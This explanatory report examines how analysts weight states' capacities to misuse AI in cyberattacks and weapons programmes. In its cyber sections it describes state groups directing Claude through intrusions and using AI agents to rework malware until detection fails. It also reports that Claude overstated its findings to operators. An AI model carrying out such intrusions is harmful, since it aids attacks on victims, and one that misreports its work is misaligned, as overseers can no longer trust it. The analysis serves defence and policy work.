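# State misuse of AI in cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and influence operations: how analysts weight national capacities

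## What does it mean to weight a country's capacity to misuse AI?

Governments can use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computer networks, to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to run covert campaigns to sway opinion abroad. Weighting a country's capacity for such misuse means judging how much each of its resources matters for a given purpose. An analyst might weigh a country's trained hackers against its computing power, or its laboratories against its stock of fissile material. Intelligence agencies, academics and AI companies all make such judgements, but in different forms. Nobody appears to have published an index that scores countries on AI misuse in all three fields, so anyone who wants such a comparison has to assemble it from work done for other purposes.

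### Three threat vectors

Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and influence operations are threat vectors, or ways a state can use AI to do harm. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, touched on all of them in a speech in Doha on 5 December 2026. She warned that AI might help people develop chemical and biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She also expected AI to scale up personalised manipulation, according to LBC's *MI6 tracking 'potentially catastrophic risks' linked to AI*.

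In a cyberattack case from the same week, US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI tool called ARTEX to get into systems at several US government agencies, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denies it. According to the security company TrendAI, Iranian-linked groups used AI to produce political posts for accounts posing as ordinary people in Britain, an influence operation covered in LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*.

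For CBRN weapons the example has to be hypothetical: scientists in an existing government weapons programme who consult an AI model when their work stalls. Secrecy and legal risk limit the public evidence on such use. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review backed by more than 30 nations and international organisations, notes that data on how states use AI in this field is often classified. Researchers who publish tests of whether AI can help with weapons also risk breaking security laws or treaties, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that no state has tried this.

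### When misuse counts as a state's

*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) defines misuse as deliberate use of a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. This definition suits a spy service that tricks a commercial chatbot, but it fits badly when a ministry trains its own hacking model, because the ministry is the creator and intends that use. It makes more sense to compare states using a definition based on the act, regardless of who built the model.

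"State" is harder to define, because it can cover more than a government's own agencies. It can include contractors. Britain, for example, has sanctioned two companies based in China for indiscriminate cyber activities and several Russian entities that carry out information warfare for the Kremlin, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *MI6 Chief says the "front line is everywhere" in first speech*. It can also include proxies, which are groups that a government encourages or merely tolerates. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), in its *Annual Threat Assessment*, expects Iranian proxies and sympathetic hackers outside Iran to go after American targets, probably with less technical skill. An analyst who counts such groups as part of Iran's capacity raises the number of attacks the country can mount more than their quality.

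Deciding who belongs to the state also takes evidence about people, and the tools they use don't provide it. ARTEX, for example, is open-source software, and researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control consoles exposed on the internet by early November 2026. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that the FBI's public alert about the tool did not connect it to the breaches of US agencies or blame China for them. Any country score that counts past incidents includes any mistakes investigators made about who was behind them.

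### Capacity, capability, intent and weight

A national capacity is a resource or ability that a state can draw on, such as trained operators, laboratories, fissile material or computing power. Capability is what the state can do in one threat vector with all its capacities combined. A country can have plenty of one capacity but little capability if it lacks another that it needs. A missing capacity is a bottleneck if no amount of the others can make up for it.

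Intent is a state's willingness to use a capability, which outsiders infer from strategy documents, statements and past acts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and divides threat into intentions and capabilities. A state's intent can exceed its capability. US intelligence agencies say Iran has a persistent intent to attack American networks, but also that it struggled to defend itself or respond in kind when Israel attacked it in cyberspace during their twelve-day war in 2025. Analysts disagree about whether a country score should include intent; the National Cyber Power Index, from Harvard's Belfer Center, does include it.

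A composite index puts several indicators on a common scale and combines them into one score. The weight of an indicator is the number that fixes how much it counts. Suppose country A scores 90 for trained operators and 40 for computing power, while country B scores 50 and 90. With equal weights B leads by 70 to 65. If operators count three times as much as computing power, A leads by 77.5 to 60. Nothing about either country has changed. (Adding up weighted scores is only one of several possible formulas, and it lets a high score offset a low one.)

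### Total capability and uplift

Many disagreements about which countries to worry about depend on an easily overlooked distinction between a state's total capability with AI and its uplift. Uplift is what the state can do with AI minus what it could do without it.

Suppose AI raises a strong state's capability from 80 to 90 on some scale, and a weak state's from 20 to 50. The weak state has gained 30 points to the strong state's 10, but the strong state is still the greater threat. In this case, it can be true both that AI mainly empowers weak states and that strong states remain the main danger.

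Even the claim that the weak state gained more depends on what the scale measures. Suppose each score is the percentage of a state's operations that succeed, and the strong state attempts 1,000 operations a year and the weak one 100.

| Measure of the gain | Strong state (80 to 90) | Weak state (20 to 50) | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 30 | Weak |
| Success rate multiplied by | 1.125 | 2.5 | Weak |
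| Failures reduced by | 50% | 37.5% | Strong |
| Extra successes a year | 100 | 30 | Strong |

The last row matters most to the people on the receiving end, and it favours the state that was already busy.

The distinction between total capability and uplift also changes what a weight means. Trained operators surely raise a state's total capability in cyberattacks, but they could raise or lower its uplift from AI. If AI replaces skilled people, states with few of them gain most, so a score of uplift should count trained operators negatively. If AI multiplies what skilled people can do, the score should count them positively, and the gap between strong and weak states widens.

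Both views have some support. A Chinese state-sponsored group used the AI company Anthropic's Claude model in a hacking campaign. Anthropic afterwards offered the replacement view as a forecast, arguing that small groups with few resources may soon mount attacks that once took state-level capabilities, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025).

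Most observed cases involve established groups doing more. In a case described in Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used the AI tool ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human choosing the targets. CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI tools before, and the group's target list grew once it did. But CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of only nine organisations. Estimating uplift also always requires a comparison with what the same operators would have managed in the same time without AI, which nobody can observe.

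Boulanin and his co-authors noticed in their expert discussions that specialists approach that comparison differently. AI researchers tend to stress the new abilities a model gives an attacker, while people who know the field under attack discount the net effect. On biological weapons, AI researchers worry that attackers now need less knowledge. Biosecurity experts answer that intent, money and practical capability still matter, and that past state programmes found such weapons neither easy nor cheap to make. The two groups disagree about what holds attackers back, and if knowledge was never scarce, making it easier to acquire adds little.

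### Words, scores and probabilities

Intelligence agencies mostly use words rather than numbers to grade each country's importance. In the 2026 threat assessment, China is the "most active and persistent" cyber threat to American networks, Russia is a persistent and advanced one, and North Korea's programme is "sophisticated and agile". Iran is also a threat, though its past successes were against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents. Readers can infer a rough order from these descriptions, but not how far apart the countries are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also publishes its judgements in words.

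Some of these words have numerical definitions. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines "probably" as a likelihood of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99 percent. The agencies write that China, North Korea and Russia "probably" maintain the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional biological agents, which puts the likelihood in the first range. All three countries get the same word, though their programmes may differ in size. The scale measures only how likely a statement is to be true, so it gives no range for "sophisticated".

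The same rules separate likelihood from confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, and forbid analysts to state both in one sentence. That is sensible, since an analyst can have strong grounds for judging that an event is as likely as not. But according to the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies have applied them inconsistently.

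Verbal assessments also assign weights by what they leave out. The 2026 assessment's chapter on threat vectors has sections on military, space, cyber and mass-destruction threats, but none on influence operations. Yet when Boulanin and colleagues asked experts to rate their concern about AI misuse from 0 to 5, 14 out of 15 gave political misuse a 5. Nine of 15 gave cyberattacks a 5, and one of 14 gave a 5 to physical attacks, a category much broader than CBRN weapons. Political misuse in that survey included surveillance as well as deception and persuasion, so it matches influence operations only loosely. A verbal weighting gives critics no figure to dispute, though they can still object to it, as The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) does in arguing that the assessment understates cyber risks.

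*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a country index by defining what to measure, breaking it into parts that should matter according to theory, and finding measurable stand-ins for each part. The framework covers a society's resilience to AI risks, so it concerns defenders, but its method and problems also apply to attackers. For example, one suggested stand-in for the supply of cybersecurity professionals is the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That number would be an equally good or bad measure of the supply of attackers. The framework also counts expertise in chemical and biological weapons as a source of vulnerability and the availability of chemical and biological specialists as a strength, though these may well be the same people.

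Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia but did not attempt a total score. They had no agreed ideal to measure the country against, and many of their data sources were themselves rankings, which show only the order of countries. They also warn that choosing weights is hard when records of past shocks are sparse. Records of AI misuse by states are sparser than those for most things people index.

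Risk models use probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. It estimates these factors once for attackers with little or no AI and again for attackers with it. In an invented example, ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5 percent chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 30 and the chance of success to 8 percent, the expected damage rises to $24 million. The uplift from AI is the ratio of the two totals, 2.4, and readers who doubt it can identify which factor they think is wrong.

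Murray and colleagues found that, across nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or strong ones more than weak. With the AI of October 2025, phishing by amateurs showed the largest uplift, while expected damage from top-tier espionage fell. The espionage result deserves suspicion because human experts, nine in all, gave estimates for only one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the uplift estimates for the others. The researchers think these simulated experts drew their ranges too narrowly, which pulled the averages down, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The scenarios also describe grades of attacker, so analysts would still have to decide which grades a given country can field.

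### Who uses the results

Defence planners want to know who can harm them most. US intelligence agencies write a yearly threat assessment, required by law, for policymakers, soldiers and domestic law enforcement. For all these readers, the right measure is total capability, along with intent and the targets' weak points, because it hardly matters to a target such as a power company whether attackers succeed through AI or through twenty years of practice.

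Officials who set export controls need to answer a narrower question: how much capability would a state lose if it could not buy a particular item? Skilled staff may deserve a heavy weight in a threat assessment but almost none here, because export controls don't take away a country's own engineers. They can limit its supply of advanced chips, and the United States restricts China's access to some of them. How much those restrictions reduce a state's capacity to misuse AI depends on whether it needs its own hardware and models. Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at TrendAI, thinks that for state-backed attackers "what matters is access".

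Other officials want probabilities so that they can set limits in advance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds built with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked quantities where the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. Such a threshold can trigger action before harm occurs, provided that its inputs are reliable.

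AI developers care about uplift, which is how much their own product adds to what a user could already get elsewhere. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Novices are a reasonable group to test if the fear is that many more people will become dangerous. But a state weapons laboratory already employs specialists. A model that greatly helps a novice might give these specialists very little, or might help with the one problem they have been stuck on for years.

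## Which national capacities matter most for AI-enabled cyberattacks?

AI does part of the work in a hacking operation, and people do the rest. How much each national capacity matters therefore depends on what work an operation required before AI and which parts of it a model can do.

### What a cyber force needed before AI

*No Shortcuts* (2022), political scientist Max Smeets's book on why governments struggle to build military cyber forces, lists five requirements: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not fixed and probably doesn't know about. Tools include the malware that lets an attacker stay inside a network and control it remotely. Infrastructure covers the servers and domain names used in an operation, and the test ranges where a team rehearses.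 Organisation is how these parts work together, for example whether military hackers can use access that an intelligence agency already has.

Smeets considers people the most important capacity. Besides the operators who carry out attacks, a cyber force needs developers, testers, system administrators and specialists who look for flaws, as well as lawyers and analysts who know the targets. He thinks outsiders overestimate the importance of zero-days. Rob Joyce, who ran the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, similarly said in a 2016 public talk that persistence gets attackers into large networks more often than zero-days do.

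*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, puts rough numbers on these requirements. It examines how well AI companies must protect their models from thieves, and defines five levels of operational capacity (OC), each by the effort a comparable operation would take.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
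| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1, broadly capable | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state institution | 100 from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

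The levels grade individual operations rather than countries, and a country that can run an OC5 operation will mostly run cheaper ones. The budget per person is about $100,000 at OC3 and OC4 and $1 million at OC5. The top two levels also assume resources that no government can acquire quickly. At OC4 these include vast existing infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and at OC5 they include access that a state has built up over decades. An AI system that did the work of 90 people would not by itself turn an OC3 group into an OC4 one, because the group would still lack those OC4 resources.

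### Why the NCSC put data, expertise and money first

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an early attempt to work out who would gain from AI over the next two years and at what point in an attack. The NCSC split attackers into three groups and attacks into five activities, and graded the uplift for each combination. From lowest to highest, the grades are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

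| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting the target (reconnaissance) | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving staff, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
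| Moving through the network (lateral movement) | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out (exfiltration) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Novices score well for uplift because they start with so little capability. If no uplift counts as 0 and significant uplift as 4, novices score 12, the middle group scores 10, and the top states score 9, or 12 if the possible uplift in malware occurs. These totals are crude, since nobody has shown that the steps between grades are equal. The NCSC still concluded that highly capable states were almost certainly best placed to use AI in advanced operations, but that conclusion concerns total capability, while the grades measure uplift.

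Oddly, the middle group gains least in the malware row. A novice benefits from having any working tool, but the middle group already has working tools and presumably lacks the means to make much better ones.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that data is the main thing a state may lack. A model can produce malware that evades current security filters only if it is trained on good examples of exploits. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had large enough collections of these, a phrase British intelligence uses for a probability of roughly 40 to 50 percent. It also thought that a lack of data was the main obstacle to automating reconnaissance and phishing on a large scale. Stealing data would ease that shortage, so a state that already stole a lot of it could expect its AI to improve.

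The NCSC judged that states need expertise in both AI and hacking. A collection of exploits is of little use without people who can train a model on it and people who can tell which exploits work. States also need money to pay these specialists and buy equipment. The agency expected states outside the top group to make moderate gains in phishing, reconnaissance and exfiltration over the following 18 months.

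This reasoning assumes that an attacker who wants advanced help from AI has to train a model to provide it, which was a reasonable assumption in early 2024. If a general-purpose model can already find flaws and write exploits, private exploit data is still an advantage, but attackers can start without it. The NCSC acknowledged a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread, and stated that its assessment assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

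*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the NCSC in May 2025, again ranked investment, good training data and expertise as the top three capacities. It predicted that only highly capable states with all three would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models.

The NCSC's view of exploits changed more. In 2024 it expected the search for flaws to keep relying on human experts, with AI bringing small gains to attackers who were already capable. By May 2025 it thought AI help in finding flaws and writing exploits was highly likely to be the most significant cyber development of the period. It still thought anyone was unlikely to automate an advanced attack from start to finish by 2027, so skilled people would have to stay involved.

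A successor, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. The agency published it alongside its annual review on 3 November 2026, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In the review, the NCSC expected attackers to use AI more to scale up familiar tactics than to find new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The agency had also seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open-source models instead of developing their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Retraining still takes data and skilled staff, but far less of both than building a model.

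### GTG-1002: Chinese espionage through a commercial model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that prompted its forecast about small groups. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

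The operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. After people entered a target's name, Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

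People made a few decisions. They approved the move from scouting to attacking and the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and they chose which data to take and keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

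Of the capacities on Smeets's list, AI mostly replaced people's hands-on work, along with much of the exploit writing. Custom tools hardly mattered, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing software and put its own programming effort into connecting that software to the model. People still supplied the targets, the framework and the approvals. They probably also did the follow-up, since there are signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

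The operators also had to be sceptical, because Claude often overstated what it had found. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. An operator who could not tell the difference would have wasted a lot of time, so expertise was now needed to check the work rather than to do it.

Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work almost certainly leaves out some of the hours that people spent building the framework or reading stolen files afterwards, because Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. Even if the estimate is accurate, the same team can handle at most ten times as many operations if people still do a tenth of the work, and at most five times as many if they do a fifth.

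### GTG-20006 and GTG-10007: spies with their own arsenal, and students

The Russian campaign shows how an established spy service uses the same kind of model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the group behind it, labelled GTG-20006, as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Investigators identified more than 20 organisations among its targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and companies that make drones or drone parts.

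The group used AI at every stage. Automated workflows registered domain names, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who took the bait. AI also extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Another set of agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and if so rebuilt it until they could not. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself.)

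That last use matters because malware developers used to have to do a lot of work to make their tools usable again once defenders learned to recognise them. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden onto defenders, "at least in theory". If so, a state needs fewer developers to keep its tools usable, though it still needs someone to design them.

GTG-20006 already had many capabilities of its own to automate. It ran families of Windows malware and phone surveillance tools, including a chain of iPhone exploits. It had also broken into at least three companies that operate hotel guest Wi-Fi, which let it reach travellers of interest. A model can help run such an operation, but someone had to decide to target hotels, know which guests mattered and gain the access needed to watch them.

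People also chose each target, and their choices reflect Russia's war. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. These designs are more useful to Russia, which has a drone industry and a front line, than to a country with neither.

The Russian group achieved more than GTG-1002. It took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. Its older arsenal could explain the difference, but Anthropic's two investigations may have covered different lengths of time, and nobody knows how the group would have done with the same arsenal and no AI.

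A smaller Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, started with less capacity. Anthropic places its operators in Changsha, Hunan province, China, and describes their work as sustained espionage but does not name an agency behind it. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

The group targeted about 50 organisations and kept Claude searching for flaws around the clock, including while its members were away. One workflow, aimed at network equipment, found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators tested exploits on copies of the products in their own lab. Their workflows reached targets around the world, but they worked hands-on only against victims inside China, so they still had to ration human attention.

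These people were young but trained, so their case is poor evidence that anyone can now run an espionage programme. But it strongly suggests that an analyst who counts only a country's uniformed cyber personnel will miss people who matter, including students and the staff of private security companies.

### What Google saw state hackers do in 2026

Google sees more than Anthropic, which sees mainly its own customers, because it can draw on its Gemini model, its other services and the break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigates. In early 2025, Google found that groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had tried AI for coding and research but had largely failed to gain any new offensive capability, according to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*. By November 2025, it had found attackers using malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running (Google Threat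 Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2025).

By May 2026, Chinese and North Korean groups were very interested in finding security flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published that month, describes how the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to examine known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. In its analysts' view, managing so many exploits would have been impractical without AI. The model replaced the work of junior analysts, while people set up the process and presumably decided where to use the results.

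Google also saw state-linked attackers experiment with a public archive of more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which a Chinese platform for reporting flaws had collected between 2010 and 2016. They gave a model access to a condensed version, rather than training it on the archive, so that it could approach new code more like an experienced analyst. This bears directly on the NCSC's argument about data, because the archive was free and using it this way required no expertise in training models. It is unclear how much the archive helped, and cases this old are no substitute for a state's secret collection.

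Other uses were more ordinary. The Iranian group APT42 used AI to find email addresses, research its targets and translate messages, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The Chinese group Basin Castle used it to profile valuable targets, write convincing lures in local languages, produce malware and fix problems after a break-in. In both cases, AI did the work of translators and research assistants, while people still chose whom to target.

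By September, Google had named the cost of the best models and powerful computing as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers steal computing power instead. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, ran a model inside cloud systems it had hijacked during a campaign against US medical facilities. Such theft weakens the case for judging what a country's hackers can do by the country's own computing power.

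When Google published that September report, it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline. Two months later, it had found attackers who automated both the discovery and the use of flaws, with no person involved. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the evidence, which came from a server its operator had left exposed. The attackers' system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but neither fact shows that a government was behind the operation.

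Even in this case, a person had built the system, connected it to several models and taken an interest in particular victims. Google distinguished the case from a fully autonomous attack, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

States have also begun using AI in cyberattacks. In November, Google found evidence that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. North Korean hackers used AI-generated photos to pose as recruiters and broke into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. They may also have used AI for much of the rest of the operation.

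Google also noticed that the publicly available attack frameworks are fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch. That may be acceptable to a criminal who needs only brief access, but a spy usually wants to keep access for months. GTG-20006 instead used AI to keep its malware hidden. It had access to the same sort of models as everyone else, so the difference probably came from its people, who knew what concealment required and built workflows to achieve it.

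### How the NCSC's forecasts held up

The NCSC was right about phishing, reconnaissance and exfiltration. The Russian, Chinese and Iranian groups all used AI for reconnaissance, and GTG-20006 relied on it for phishing and handling stolen data. The NCSC also correctly predicted that AI would speed up existing methods more than it would produce new ones. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations in Britain in the year to August 2026 began with one of four familiar methods, which were exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts and exploiting remote services.

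The NCSC's January 2024 assessment was too cautious about lateral movement. It expected AI to give even the most capable states minimal uplift there over the next two years. Twenty months later, once an operator had given permission, Claude was trying stolen passwords across the networks of GTG-1002's victims and working out what each one opened. A skilled human could have done the same, but that is also true of reconnaissance, where the NCSC did count saved effort as uplift.

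The NCSC forecast that nobody was likely to automate an advanced attack from start to finish by 2027. That forecast has held so far, though more narrowly than it might seem. The system that Google found in November automated two stages, against popular web applications whose makers had already announced fixes. That falls well short of breaking into a defended ministry and staying there. Anthropic found espionage tasks, such as renewing stolen access and copying files, running on a schedule with nobody involved, but people had chosen the victims.

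On exploits, the May 2025 assessment improved on the 2024 one. GTG-10007's run of possible zero-days and APT45's mass testing both fit the prediction that finding flaws would matter most. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. But according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, the 2026 average was only 11 a month, so August may have been an outlier. The count also covers attackers of all kinds, and factors other than AI could have caused a rise.

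The NCSC was less accurate about who would benefit. It linked better zero-day discovery to skilled attackers who could retrain models or build their own. GTG-10007 was skilled, but it got its results using a commercial model, notes it built up over time and a lab. Anthropic calls GTG-1002 well-resourced and professionally run, which fits the forecast on money and expertise. The group doesn't fit the forecast on data, because Anthropic describes a commercial model and standard tools, with no specially trained AI.

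Secret exploit data may still be useful. AI companies catch the attackers who use their products, and a state that has trained its own model on its own exploits has little reason to use those products for its most sensitive work. The states that the NCSC thought best placed are therefore the least likely to appear in these cases. The hacking programmes of the United States and its allies also seldom feature in reports by American companies. The evidence weighs against the idea that a state needs such data before AI can help it with advanced operations, but gives almost no indication of how large an advantage the data provides.

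### Which capacities have lost weight, and which have kept it

Staff numbers matter less than they used to. Suppose a state wants to spy on 200 organisations, and each takes one operator a month. Twenty operators need ten months and 200 operators need one. If AI does 85 percent of the work, the small team needs a month and a half and the large one less than five days (ignoring the AI's running time). The large team is still ten times faster, but its lead has shrunk from nine months to about six weeks, a delay that matters little for most espionage. Headcount still matters for a state that has a very long list of targets or wants to hit all of them at once, as at the start of a war.

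The expertise of a small core of people matters at least as much as before. Someone has to build the framework, notice when the model's output is false and correct the model when its activity attracts attention. Anthropic argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals. But it also reports that several of the most serious break-ins it investigated came from operations in which a person directed every step, which is evidence against applying the claim to every sort of target. A good measure would therefore give less weight to the size of a country's cyber force and more to whether the country has a few hundred people with this expertise, wherever they work.

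Exploits for known flaws are becoming easier to produce, so a state's stock of them deserves little weight, but they still take some effort. After fixes for two flaws in the web programming language PHP came out in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work. A team with a lab and a tester can sort through such material, so test facilities, which Smeets counts as infrastructure, may have become more valuable.

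It would be sensible to lower the weight for the number of zero-days a state holds and leave the weight for its ability to produce them unchanged. A group that included two undergraduates may have found more than a dozen zero-days in a month, which suggests that more groups can now build a stockpile. Stockpiles probably also lose their value faster, because defenders use AI to search for flaws too. An NCSC pilot project found hundreds of potential flaws in British government code. But a count of possible flaws is little evidence of their quality, and the reliable ways into well-defended systems that OC5 operations depend on may be as scarce as ever.

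Offensive tools have lost more importance than any other national capacity. GTG-1002 managed with free software, and GTG-20006 automated the repair of its malware. Writing offensive tools was also the most common use of AI among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity by March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The Russian case suggests that custom malware still helps spies stay hidden, but counting it separately now adds little to a country score that already measures expert staff.

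AI can register domains and configure servers, so that part of an attack's infrastructure now depends on money. A position in the networks that carry traffic is harder to obtain with AI. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relays for disguising where its traffic comes from, but the network also needs routers and mobile devices in other places. The hotel Wi-Fi companies gave GTG-20006 a similar position, and a state can also gain one by tapping cables that run through its territory. Such positions remain important, and they favour states with long-running programmes.

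Organisation may matter more than it used to, because easier break-ins produce more access and more stolen data. AI helps with the sorting: Claude ranked GTG-1002's findings by intelligence value, and GTG-10007 had a pipeline that summarised and scored what it collected. But a state still needs people who know what their government wants to find out, pass access to the right team and get stolen designs to engineers who can use them. Criminals can sell data to whoever wants it, but a spy agency gains little from stealing more than its government can use. Organisation is also the hardest capacity to observe from outside, so country scores probably underrate it.

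A score now has to include access to AI models and the money to run them, both of which Smeets's list omits. Google's finding about cost supports giving them substantial weight. The hijacked cloud systems and GTG-1002's use of Claude suggest that a score should measure what a state's hackers can obtain, legally or not, which may be much more than their country owns.

These judgements apply to espionage and theft, which make up nearly all the evidence on states, and may not hold for sabotage. British and EU governments blame Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people, but the account in Boston 25 News does not mention AI. To damage a physical process, attackers need to understand the particular equipment and often need a copy to practise on. The New York Times reported in 2011 that the builders of Stuxnet, the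 malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, first tested it on real centrifuges. An AI model can explain how industrial controllers work, but it cannot provide the equipment needed for such tests. For sabotage, analysts should therefore give engineers and test equipment most of the weight they had before AI, at least until a case shows otherwise.

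## Which national capacities matter most for chemical and biological weapons made with AI help?

Nearly all of a cyberattack happens on computers, so an AI agent can do much of it. But people have to physically make a chemical or biological weapon, check that it works, produce enough of it and deliver it. AI can advise them and suggest designs. Analysts disagree about how much that helps, largely because they disagree about what held past weapons programmes back. If programmes lacked knowledge that a model can now supply, laboratories, equipment and the will to build a weapon deserve most of the weight. If they lacked experience that teams build up over years, AI changes much less.

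### The case for experienced teams

In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argued that well-funded biological weapons programmes often got poor results because they lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and pass on in person. Written instructions do not fully carry this skill, because a scientist who writes down a procedure leaves out much of what makes it work, often without noticing.

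Her main case is the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. She and Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess such weapons, interviewed scientists who had worked there. They concluded that documents alone were not enough to transfer a weapon from one Soviet institute to another, because even with detailed procedures the receiving institute needed people from the original team to make them work. A foreign state that stole the same documents would have had more difficulty using them.

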